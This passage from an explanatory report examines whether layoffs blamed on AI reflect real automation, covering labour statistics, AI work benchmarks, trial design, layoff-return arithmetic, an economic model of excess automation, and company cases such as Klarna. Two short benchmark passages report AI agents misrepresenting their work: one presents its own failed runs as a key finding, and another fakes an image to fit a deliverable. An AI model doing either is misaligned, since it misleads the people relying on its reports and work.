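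Andy Challenger, quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), said that consumer products makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and that they were tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how work gets done. By that description, many of the November cuts were made in anticipation of changes to the work.

### What the labour data show

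Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, disputes that AI is already taking over jobs on a large scale. She told Human Resources Director in October that "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

Official figures published in early December were weak but did not show whether AI was responsible, since a single month of slow hiring can have many causes. American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Challenger counted 75,321 job cuts for the same month, more than 12 times the net loss, because its count includes cuts planned for later and does not subtract hiring by other employers.

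Challenger's totals give some reason to suspect relabelling. AI-attributed cuts were nearly 88,000 higher from January to November than in the same months of 2025, yet total cuts outside government fell by 22%, from about 863,000 to 669,000. Much of that fall came from retailers and warehousing companies, and probably had little to do with relabelling.

Technology companies offer a better comparison because they have cited AI more than any other industry. Their cuts for all reasons rose by only about 25,000. Even if they made just half of the additional AI-attributed cuts, or 44,000, their cuts for other reasons would have fallen by about 19,000. They may really have had fewer other reasons to cut jobs, but some may also have started citing AI for layoffs they would have called restructuring a year earlier.

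Gartner likewise attributed less than 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI productivity gains, whereas employers blamed AI for 4.5% of the cuts in Challenger's count for that year. The two analyses cover different periods and sets of layoffs, so the gap does not measure AI washing. Part of the gap would also come from cuts that employers made in anticipation of AI or to pay for it.

### Evidence that some displacement is real

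AI is sometimes the real reason for a job cut. De Lima, Johnston and Malin, researchers at the financial data company S&P Global, analysed a special survey of businesses around the world. Over the previous 12 months, the percentage that had reduced staff because of AI was 5 points higher than the percentage that had added staff because of it. Among large enterprises, the gap was 8 points. An earlier report had found a neutral to slightly positive effect on staffing.

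The balance would be minus 5 if, for example, AI led 10% of businesses to add staff and 15% to cut staff. It counts businesses, not jobs, so it can't show how many people lost work. It ranged across countries from minus 6 in the United Kingdom to plus 9 in Italy.

The result is more convincing because businesses cut jobs in areas such as administration, translation and customer service, and partly made up for the cuts by creating technical jobs to manage AI. Translation is one of the most common uses of AI, and 62% of organisations in a related S&P Global survey already used AI to translate. If AI were only a pretext, businesses would have less reason to cut jobs so close to what the software does. This match is not proof, because companies have long moved customer service and office work abroad too. Businesses answering a survey also have less to gain from a flattering explanation than a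 chief executive addressing investors.

Large companies expected more of this over the next 12 months, with a forecast balance of minus 13, while small and medium-sized businesses expected slightly positive effects. Small firms often use AI to take on more work with their existing staff.

Some displacement happens without a layoff. One person interviewed for the research, who worked at a small American education business, said many companies now use AI where they would once have hired a young person. Challenger's count of job cuts cannot include people who were never hired, so researchers also study hiring, as in the work on GitHub Copilot.

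De Lima and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading their results as evidence of large-scale displacement. Of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide, 83% had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. AI could not be the only reason so many companies had shrunk, and the researchers think other factors were often at least as important. Organisations in the related survey said that only 37% of their AI projects from the past year were live and delivering value, and that 22% of projects aimed to run without any human involvement. Most companies had little AI in place that could have taken over a whole job.

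The evidence therefore suggests that AI has replaced a limited number of workers, and that in more cuts employers expected to use AI later, needed the money for AI or used it as an excuse. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many cuts fall into each category.

### Questions to ask about a layoff announcement

An outsider can often narrow down the explanation for a particular layoff by asking the following questions.

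- **Which tasks does AI now do, and since when?** A company that has replaced work should be able to name it and give a date before the layoff. As Human Resources Director points out, a plan that is vague about which tasks will change and what staff will learn is hard to tell from ordinary cost cutting.
- **How much of the work does it finish without help?** A pilot, a purchase of software licences or a count of employees who use a chatbot does not answer this. A drop in the number of customer requests that reach a person would be better evidence.
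- **What else was happening to the business?** Sales, debt, lost contracts and earlier hiring are usually in a listed company's accounts. It also helps to look at competitors with the same software. If only the ones with falling sales cut staff, AI is probably not the main reason.
- **Where is the saved money going?** If spending on AI is rising and the layoffs fall on departments that barely use it, the cut is probably paying for the spending. What executives tell employees or investors about the budget may be more informative than the press release.
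- **When will the jobs go?** A target for 2030 is a forecast. The company should be able to say what the AI has to achieve before each round of cuts, and what it will do if the AI falls short.
- **Does the work come back?** Over the following year, job advertisements, new contractors and hiring in other countries can show whether people are still doing it. An advertisement for the same job in a cheaper city is strong evidence that AI did not replace the person who held it.

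## Testing whether AI can do the work

An employer that expects AI to replace staff can test this before cutting anyone. It needs to find out which parts of a job AI can do, how often AI gets them right, and whether the remaining staff can cover the rest.

### From tasks to jobs

A job consists of many tasks. A claims handler at an insurer reads documents, checks them against the policy, works out a payment, writes to the customer, takes phone calls and argues with repair shops. AI might do the first four well and the last two badly. An employer that automates most of a job's tasks can cut the job only if someone else can take over the rest.

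Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers who each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total. AI does the work that filled 60% of the hours in each job, which is 240 hours. Checking its output takes people 60 hours, or 15% of the original total. That frees 180 hours a week (45%) and leaves 220 hours of work for people.

If all ten handlers work in one office and any of them can take any claim, six people can do the remaining work with 20 hours to spare, so the insurer can remove four posts.

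Now suppose each handler works alone in a different branch, where customers expect somebody at the desk. Each has 18 free hours a week and 22 hours of work that nobody else can do. The insurer can't cut any of these posts, though it could offer part-time contracts or give the handlers other work. The same is true if each handler covers a type of insurance that nobody else knows.

Pairing the handlers doesn't necessarily allow the insurer to cut posts. If two handlers work in each of five branches, each pair has 44 hours of work left per week, four more than one person works. Unless the insurer can move those four hours elsewhere, it has to keep all ten posts.

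If checking took up 25% of the hours instead of 15%, the single office would need 260 hours of work from people and could cut only three posts.

### How errors compound

Many tasks consist of steps that depend on each other. Suppose AI gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and any one error spoils the result. The chance that it completes a 20-step task correctly is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

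An AI that seems almost perfect at each step would fail a third of these tasks. To complete 95% of the tasks, it would have to get 99.74% of steps right.

An early error can also be hard to see in the finished work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks from their own research organisation. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

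Checking and retrying can greatly raise reliability. If a check after each step catches 80% of errors, and the AI then tries again with the same 98% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 92% of the time. A perfect check would raise that to 99%. But a retry helps little if the AI misunderstood the instructions, because it will probably misunderstand them again.

Suppose a claim takes an hour by hand, reviewing a claim that AI has completed takes nine minutes, and a handler redoes every failed claim from scratch. At 67% reliability, the average claim takes 29 minutes of staff time, including 20 minutes spent redoing failures. At 92%, it takes 14 minutes. If staff time costs $40 an hour, the automatic checks are worth buying if they cost less than $10 per claim.

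### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced it in October 2025. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects in 23 categories of work, from freelancers on the Upwork marketplace. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

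The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This is still the highest score on the leaderboard, which does not yet include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

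Some of the increase came from a better setup. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. The newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours. They also had a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

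That kind of checking can use up much of the saving. If every project had used Fable 5's full $150 limit, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average price of $633 for the professional's work. Most projects probably cost less than the limit, but the $950 leaves out the cost of having a person find the 16% that are good enough.

Leaving the judging to AI is risky. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the work it approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. A judge could discover the mismatch only by opening the 3D model.

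The results are more encouraging on compounding errors, since agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Hours of human work are not the same as steps for an AI, and agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. The 20-step formula therefore shows why long tasks are risky, but it is a poor way to predict how an agent will do on any particular one.

### GDPval and other tests

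AI scores much higher on GDPval, a test created by OpenAI. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and most call for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI's guide to the test, an expert in the field ranks the AI's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which.

When OpenAI introduced the test in autumn 2025, the best score was 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. In the latest comparisons with human professionals, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time.

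Today's best models would probably do better. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the GDPval tasks to compare models, and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes an earlier version of this ranking, in which Fable 5 was 266 points ahead of GPT-5.5, enough to win about 82% of direct comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, practically level with two other models. An employer can't use these ratings to compare the models with its staff, because the scale is anchored to another AI model.

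GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval tasks and 6% of RLI projects, but the two tests measure different work. Windfall Trust points out that GDPval tasks come with detailed specifications. Freelance briefs often omit details. RLI also includes many video, audio and 3D design projects that require agents to use specialised software. GDPval is therefore more relevant to an insurer whose claims handlers mostly write reports from complete files, and RLI is more relevant to an architecture firm.

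Neither test covers everything an employer might want to automate. Other tests add long workflows and specialist fields. The scores below come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026).

| Test | Type of work | Top score in the source |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and consulting | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
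| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional workflows in 55 fields | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| AutomationBench | Workflows in business software | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| GDPx | Specialist work in 11 fields, including chip design and trading | 12% |

The percentages can't be compared across tests because each test has its own tasks and scoring. Results can also change quickly. On AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% in July, less than half its successor's score. Fable 5, the leader on RLI, had scored 17.4% on AutomationBench, so newer models might well do better on RLI too.

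### Test scores and workplace results

AI output can meet most of a task's requirements and still not be ready to use. Hong and colleagues applied the standards they use for their own staff to work by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the researchers would have rejected or sent back every task. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment, such as designing a clear graphic from examples of the house style. The researchers had dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and their organisation now partly automates that step.

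Studies of AI in use have mostly looked at tools that help employees. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an early AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, and less experienced agents gained the most. At that rate, 87 agents could do the work of 100, which is a useful gain but far from replacing the whole team.

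*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 software tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's coding agents are far more capable, so the slowdown is weak evidence about their effect. But the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason for a company to time the work instead of asking staff or managers how it went.

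More recent evidence covers many more companies but is less direct. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) used the relationship between share prices and weekly agent use to estimate American listed companies' exposure to AI agents, then compared this exposure with growth in job advertisements, using data on 34.8 million advertisements. Each standard deviation of additional exposure was associated with 2.11% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, with the effect concentrated in non-senior jobs. This fits with agents taking over some junior work, but employers may also have held back on hiring because they expected agents to improve.

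Businesses are using the better models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users send three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they did seven months earlier, and that use grew faster where gains on GDPval were larger. But more use can mean more output from the same staff. OpenAI and Upwork found in *Work at the Frontier* that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work.

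A company might get less from AI than the tests suggest. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not imply that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. At work, somebody first has to find out what the task is. The file may be incomplete, the customer may change their mind, and the person who can explain last year's odd figures may be away.

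Employees also notice things that nobody asked about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a case in which a homeowner is choosing between two dates for selling her flat. An agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify for a tax break, but did not mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. A test that marked only the answer to her question would have given the agent full credit.

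Tests can also understate how well AI would work in a particular company. An insurer doesn't need an agent that can edit video, and it can give its agent past claims, written rules and access to the right systems. It can also send difficult claims to a person, whereas RLI counts a project as a failure unless the agent finishes it alone.

### Whether companies overestimate AI

The claim that companies overestimate AI's ability to replace workers was largely right in the autumn of 2025, when Gartner surveyed its 350 executives, if it refers to whole jobs. The best agents could complete one in 40 freelance projects to a professional standard, and the best model matched professionals on fewer than half of GDPval's well-specified tasks. Companies that cut whole jobs then, expecting a general-purpose agent to do them, were probably mistaken, though it was reasonable to expect AI to save some hours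 on drafting and research.

By December 2026 the claim needs to be narrower. AI produces many office documents at least as well as professionals do, and a company that still plans around the agents of 2025 may be underestimating it. A company that expects AI to do a whole professional job unaided would still usually be overestimating it, judging by RLI and by the work that Hong and colleagues would have sent back. Customer service is harder to judge from these results because RLI excludes work that involves direct contact with clients.

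AI also seems to be improving gradually across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow sets of them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. If AI is improving this way, a company can learn a good deal by repeating the same trial every few months.

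### A trial before the cut

The insurer with ten handlers could first spend two weeks logging how they use their time, including the phone calls and small favours that don't appear in job descriptions. Then, for perhaps three months, it could have the AI process a copy of every claim while the handlers process the originals as usual. None of the AI's decisions would reach customers.

Experienced reviewers would judge a random sample of both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the AI. They would record whether they could send each decision out unchanged and how many minutes any correction took. If 90% of 400 AI decisions were acceptable, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The AI's results should be compared with the handlers' results, because people also make mistakes.

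A trial needs to measure the cost of errors as well as their number, because some errors cost much more than others. If 2% of decisions contain a mistake that costs $50 to fix, the average cost is $1 per claim. If one decision in 1,000 wrongly rejects a claim and leads to a $20,000 dispute, the average is $20. Even a trial of 1,000 claims with no such error could not rule out a true rate of about three in 1,000, which would cost $60 per claim, more than a handler earns in an hour.

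Rare cases need a separate test for the same reason. A type of claim that comes up once in 500 has about a 13% chance of not appearing among 1,000 claims. The insurer should take rare claims from its archive, such as those involving suspected fraud, a death or a policy with contradictory terms, and run them through the system to check whether the AI handles them correctly and whether it passes them to a person when it can't.

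The trial should also include the busiest weeks of the year. Suppose a storm raises the weekly claims workload from 400 hours to 600, and the AI can take over only 30% of those hours because many of the claims are unusual. If checking the AI's work still takes a quarter of the time it saves, people have 465 hours of work left. Ten handlers on 40-hour weeks could manage with 6.5 hours of overtime each, but six would need 37.5 hours each.

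If the AI passes these tests, the insurer can let it handle real claims and have six handlers run the department for two or three months, including a busy period. The other four do different work but stay available. This tests directly whether six people are enough, and the insurer can reverse it in a day. The managers should write down beforehand what would count as failure, such as a backlog of more than three days or a rise in complaints, because they will find it harder to be strict once they have announced the saving.

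## Calculating the return on a job cut

Once an employer has decided that AI can do the work, the return on a job cut comes down to six amounts:

net gain = wages saved − severance − integration − AI running costs − lost output − rehiring

Wages saved means the pay, benefits, taxes and overheads for the jobs cut. Integration is the one-off cost of connecting the AI to the company's systems and training people to use it. Lost output is the value of what the smaller team no longer gets done, including sales to customers who leave. Rehiring is the cost of finding, training and paying anyone the company takes back on.

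### A team of 100

Suppose a company has a team of 100 people with a loaded cost of $80,000 each, or $8 million a year. It installs AI and cuts 30 jobs at the start of the year, which saves $2.4 million a year. Severance of $20,000 per person costs $0.6 million, integration costs $0.5 million and the AI costs $0.7 million a year to run. The company gains $0.6 million in the first year, a return of 33% on the $1.8 million it spent.

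By the summer, the other 70 people may have fallen behind on their work. If the company then rehires ten people at 10% higher pay, it pays them $440,000 for the rest of the year. Hiring and training them costs $15,000 each, or another $150,000, which leaves $10,000 of the gain. Gartner's forecast of a 30% rehiring rate would mean rehiring nine people.

| $ million | No rehiring | Ten people rehired at mid-year |
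|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Severance | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Integration | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Running the AI | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Pay of rehired staff | 0 | −0.44 |
| Hiring and training | 0 | −0.15 |
| **Net gain, first year** | **0.60** | **0.01** |
| **Net gain, second year** | **1.70** | **0.82** |

The return is much better in the second year because severance, integration and hiring are one-off costs. Measuring only the first year can therefore understate the return. Over two years the company gains $2.3 million without rehiring and $0.83 million with it.

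None of these figures includes lost output. If the team's output is worth the $8 million the company pays in wages, losing 7.5% of it would cancel the first-year gain even without rehiring. In the second year, it would take a loss of about 21%. The wage bill is a low estimate of the output's value, because companies don't usually keep a team that brings in less than it costs. If the output is worth $12 million, a 5% loss would cancel the first-year gain. Some losses come later, for example when a business customer with a two-year contract decides not to renew, and in that case a first-year test overstates the return.

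The wage saving may also be smaller than it looks. Loaded cost includes overheads such as rent, which the company may have to keep paying for years under its lease. If $10,000 of each person's $80,000 is overhead that continues after the cut, the company saves $2.1 million instead of $2.4 million, and the first-year gain halves to $0.3 million.

The percentage also depends on the accounting. A finance department might subtract the AI's running costs from the wage saving and count only severance and integration as money spent. The gain is still $0.6 million, but the ROI becomes 55% because the company divides the gain by $1.1 million. Two companies may report different returns on identical cuts, so comparing the gains in dollars is safer.

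### A budget saving is not a return on the AI

The company could have saved $2.4 million in wages by cutting 30 posts without buying any AI. The AI's contribution is the work that the remaining 70 people could not have done without it.

If orders had already fallen and the team had only enough work for 90 people, the company could have cut ten posts without AI, saving $0.8 million in wages and paying $0.2 million in severance. Those ten posts account for the whole first-year gain of $0.6 million. The other 20 saved $1.6 million, which equals the combined cost of their severance, the integration and the AI. The accounts would show a 33% return on the project even though the AI had produced no net gain so far.

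This is why we have to compare the company's results with what they would have been over the same period without the layoffs. The company could still have bought the AI. The $0.6 million is the gain over neither buying the AI nor cutting jobs, so it combines the effects of both. To separate them, we need to know what all 100 people would have produced with the same AI.

### Keeping all 100 people

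If the AI raises the output of the full team by 15%, and the company values output at the $8 million wage bill, the extra output is worth $1.2 million. That just covers the $1.2 million for integration and the first year of running the AI, but only if there is demand for the extra output. In the second year the company would gain $0.5 million, compared with $1.7 million from the cut.

But this comparison uses two different AIs. For 70 people to do the work of 100, each has to produce 43% more. If the AI raises each person's output by only 15%, the 70 people produce about 80% of the old output, and the company loses work worth $1.56 million a year. The table compares the two choices with the same AI in each row. Amounts are in millions of dollars and assume no rehiring.

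| Gain in output per person | Is the extra output wanted? | Keep 100, year 1 | Keep 100, year 2 | Cut 30, year 1 | Cut 30, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Yes | 0 | +0.50 | −0.96 | +0.14 |
| 15% | No | −1.20 | −0.70 | −0.96 | +0.14 |
| 43% | Yes | +2.23 | +2.73 | +0.60 | +1.70 |
| 43% | No | −1.20 | −0.70 | +0.60 | +1.70 |

Keeping everyone is better in both rows where there is demand for the extra output, and cutting is better in the other two. Better AI makes a cut more profitable, but it also makes each person more productive, so the company loses more output for each person it cuts. With the 15% gain, cutting one person saves $80,000 but loses $92,000 of output.

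Few companies are at either extreme. A claims department can't process more claims than customers make, but a software team may have a backlog of several years. If a company has to lower its prices to sell more, its extra output is worth less than its existing output. With the 43% gain, the cut becomes the better choice in the second year if extra output is worth less than about 70% as much as existing output.

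The size of the cut also matters. If the AI raises output per worker by 15% and there is no demand for more output, 87 people can do the work of 100, so the company should consider cutting 13 jobs rather than 30. That saves $1.04 million a year in wages. After severance, integration and running costs, the company loses $0.42 million in the first year and gains $0.34 million in each later year, so it breaks even early in the third year. Such a company would have to wait more than two years to recover its money, or would do better not to buy the AI. A 15% gain is realistic, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured about that much in customer support.

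Taxes raise the return on replacing workers with software. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective American tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. The labour rate includes income and payroll taxes and employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance. As a rough illustration, suppose a task costs $100 before tax whether a person or a program does it. Adding these rates brings the cost to $125.50 for the person and $105 for the program, so a company saves $20.50 by switching, even though the work takes just as many resources as before.

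### The AI Layoff Trap

The calculation so far ignores that laid-off workers are also customers. When they spend less, other companies sell less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect mathematically. In its model, layoffs can be profitable for each company that makes them and still leave all the companies worse off.

The model has N identical companies in one industry. Replacing a worker with AI saves a company s, which is the wage w minus the cost of the AI. The worker used to spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. After the layoff, a new job or benefits replace a fraction η of that income, and the rest is gone. For each worker replaced, the industry therefore loses sales of

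ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The companies share the market equally, so the one that made the cut loses only ℓ/N and its competitors lose the rest. Leaving integration costs aside, a company gains from a cut whenever s > ℓ/N. The companies as a group lose whenever s < ℓ. The trap is the range where both are true:

ℓ/N < s < ℓ

Suppose ten companies each pay their workers $80,000 a year, and AI that replaces one worker costs $60,000 a year. The saving s is $20,000 per job. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products and those laid off recover 30% of their lost income, the lost spending ℓ is $28,000 per job, and each company's share of that is $2,800. The table shows how one company's yearly profit changes if it cuts 30 jobs or keeps them.

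| | The other nine keep their staff | The other nine cut 30 posts each |
|---|---|---|
| This company keeps its staff | 0 | −$756,000 |
| This company cuts 30 posts | +$516,000 | −$240,000 |

Whatever the others do, the company is $516,000 better off if it cuts. All ten therefore cut, and each ends up $240,000 worse off than if none had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that understand the problem still cut, because each would gain by breaking any agreement not to. Only a monopolist would keep its workers, since it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. With these numbers, two competing companies are enough to set off the layoffs.

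A survey like Gartner's could not detect this effect, because the lost sales hurt companies alike, whether or not they cut jobs. In both columns of the table, the company does better by cutting, so comparing companies that cut with those that did not would suggest that layoffs pay.

AI in this example is expensive, at three quarters of the wage. In the 100-person team it costs about $23,000 per post, close to the 30% of the wage that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use in their own illustration. At 30%, s is $56,000, twice the lost sales, and replacing some workers raises the industry's total profit. Companies still automate too much. The model assumes that each further task is harder to integrate than the last, and a company in a crowded market almost ignores lost sales and keeps automating until the next task would cost as much to integrate as it saves. In the illustration, companies automate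 twice as much as would be best for them jointly. Working through the profit equation shows that their profits are then the same as if none of them had automated anything, while the workers are poorer.

### Assumptions and objections

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas keep the basic model simple. All companies are identical and make one decision at the same time. Wages are fixed, each automated task removes one worker, and AI produces exactly as much as the person did. Owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. In extensions to the model, falling wages and spending by owners reduce the excess automation but don't generally remove it. AI that produces more than people increases the excess, because each company also automates to take customers from the others, and these gains cancel out when all of them do this.

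It is a strong assumption that workers spend half their income on one industry's products. If the ten companies sold insurance and workers spent 5% of their income on it, ℓ would be $2,800 and the cuts would raise profits at all ten. The trap is more plausible for the economy as a whole, where many industries cut jobs at once and each loses customers who worked in the others. For this reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem. They also accept that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to show up in profits, and they describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

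In February 2026 Citrini Research published a similar argument, a scenario in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis. MacDonell, a critic quoted by Finviz, replied that production generates income, which must go to someone who will probably spend it. A partial answer, under the model, is that people who live on profits tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. In the ten-company example, owners would have to spend 140% of the savings on the industry's products to make up for the lost sales.

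That answer leaves out the $60,000 a year that each company pays for the AI. The model counts this money only so far as it creates new jobs for the people who were laid off, but the money also pays engineers, builders, electricity companies and others. If half of it came back to the industry as spending, the industry would gain $30,000 per post, more than the $28,000 lost. Much of the money may go abroad or to wealthy shareholders, so the true figure could be far lower, but leaving out this spending makes the trap look more likely than it is.

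Companies in the basic model produce as much after the layoffs as before and sell all of it, so the lost spending shows up entirely as lower prices. Those lower prices hurt the companies' profits but help anyone who still has an income. Albrecht made a similar point against the Citrini scenario in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, arguing that when an AI-hit software company loses revenue, its customers' costs fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up incomes in dollars, understates what consumers gain from more productive AI.

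The most important omission is probably the central bank. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find the same basic problem across the whole economy. In their model, automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of it, and companies ignore the effect on each other's sales. If policymakers do nothing, this can cause a slump. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, companies invest more, output grows, and in time workers can consume more than before, even though their share of income is smaller.

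This remedy has limits. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so at first, keeping everyone in work requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank may not tolerate the inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf suggest adding employment subsidies or cuts in taxes on labour, which would hold down inflation by making people cheaper to employ and would also support workers' spending. They argue that policy could determine whether AI brings a slump or a boom, and do not predict a slump.

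### Taxing automation

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. A November revision makes softer claims. The tax would charge each company for the sales its competitors lose, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N) per worker replaced. In the ten-company example that is $25,200, more than the $20,000 saving, so no company would cut jobs. In an industry where some automation is worthwhile, the tax would reduce it without stopping it. Retraining helps in the model because it raises η, the share of lost income that workers recover. A tax on profits does not change the decision to automate, because it takes the same percentage either way.

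In the model, a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, also would not change how much companies automate. Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, objects that this result follows from how the model defines the payment, which enters the equations as a constant and so cannot affect any decision. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues that people with a secure income could afford to retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise η. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result does not cover every design of basic income. Some people might use the money to work less, so whether a basic income would raise η is an open question that can't be answered with this model.

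Santens also rejects the comparison with a tax on pollution. He thinks automation is usually good and that the harm comes from tying people's income to their jobs. He would tax automation to pay for a basic income, without trying to slow automation down.

A tax per worker replaced would be hard to collect because the authorities would have to know which jobs AI had taken over, and employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, audits of what companies buy and mandatory reporting. They also warn that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad.

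The right rate depends on whether AI will replace workers or make them more valuable, which nobody yet knows. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell, whose research TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026) summarises, argue that any fixed policy is too fragile while this is unclear. In the equations of *The AI Layoff Trap*, for example, if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would be above 1 and each layoff would add to other companies' sales. Companies would then automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation instead of taxing it.

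## What happened at companies after they cut staff

Klarna hired a small number of people and kept its AI, and Ford spent three years adding experienced engineers, not all of them former employees. Journalists often overstate these cases by citing them as companies that replaced people with AI and then had to hire them back. Surveys on rehiring are also easy to misread, because some count companies and others count jobs, and several of the best-known numbers are forecasts.

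### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. The 700 was an estimate of workload, not job losses. Klarna paused hiring and reduced its support team, according to Capitol Technology University's *AI and Job Replacement* (2026).

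In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Klarna began recruiting human agents again that year, the Associated Press reported (Bussewitz 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*). A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune that complex and sensitive cases needed people, and that the company had directly hired a "small number" of highly skilled staff (Hong 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*).

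Klarna kept expanding the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. Even if Klarna had hired 100 people, they would have done only about 12% of that work. On these figures, Klarna reversed a small part of the change, though Gaskin, an editor at Corporate Compliance Insights, calls it the most public test case of companies backtracking.

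Klarna reported these figures itself, and the saving on agents does not account for customers who left after a bad experience with the chatbot. Capitol Technology University writes that the returns fell short of Klarna's expectations, but gives no numbers. The evidence is consistent with Klarna having automated too many customer conversations, corrected the mistake and kept most of the saving.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

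In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs, a decision it later reversed completely. The bank said a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

The bank withdrew the cuts in August and apologised to the employees. It acknowledged that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the decision and that the jobs were not redundant.

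The number of calls a bot answers is a poor guide to how many people a call centre needs. If a bot takes 2,000 short calls a week while customers make more calls of other kinds, the staff can be busier than before. The bank would have seen this in its overtime and waiting times if it had checked them before the announcement. The mistake was easy to correct because the bank discovered it within weeks and it involved only 45 jobs.

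### Ford

Ford had increasingly relied on automated systems to check the quality of its designs and parts. In June 2026, Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly believed it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements.

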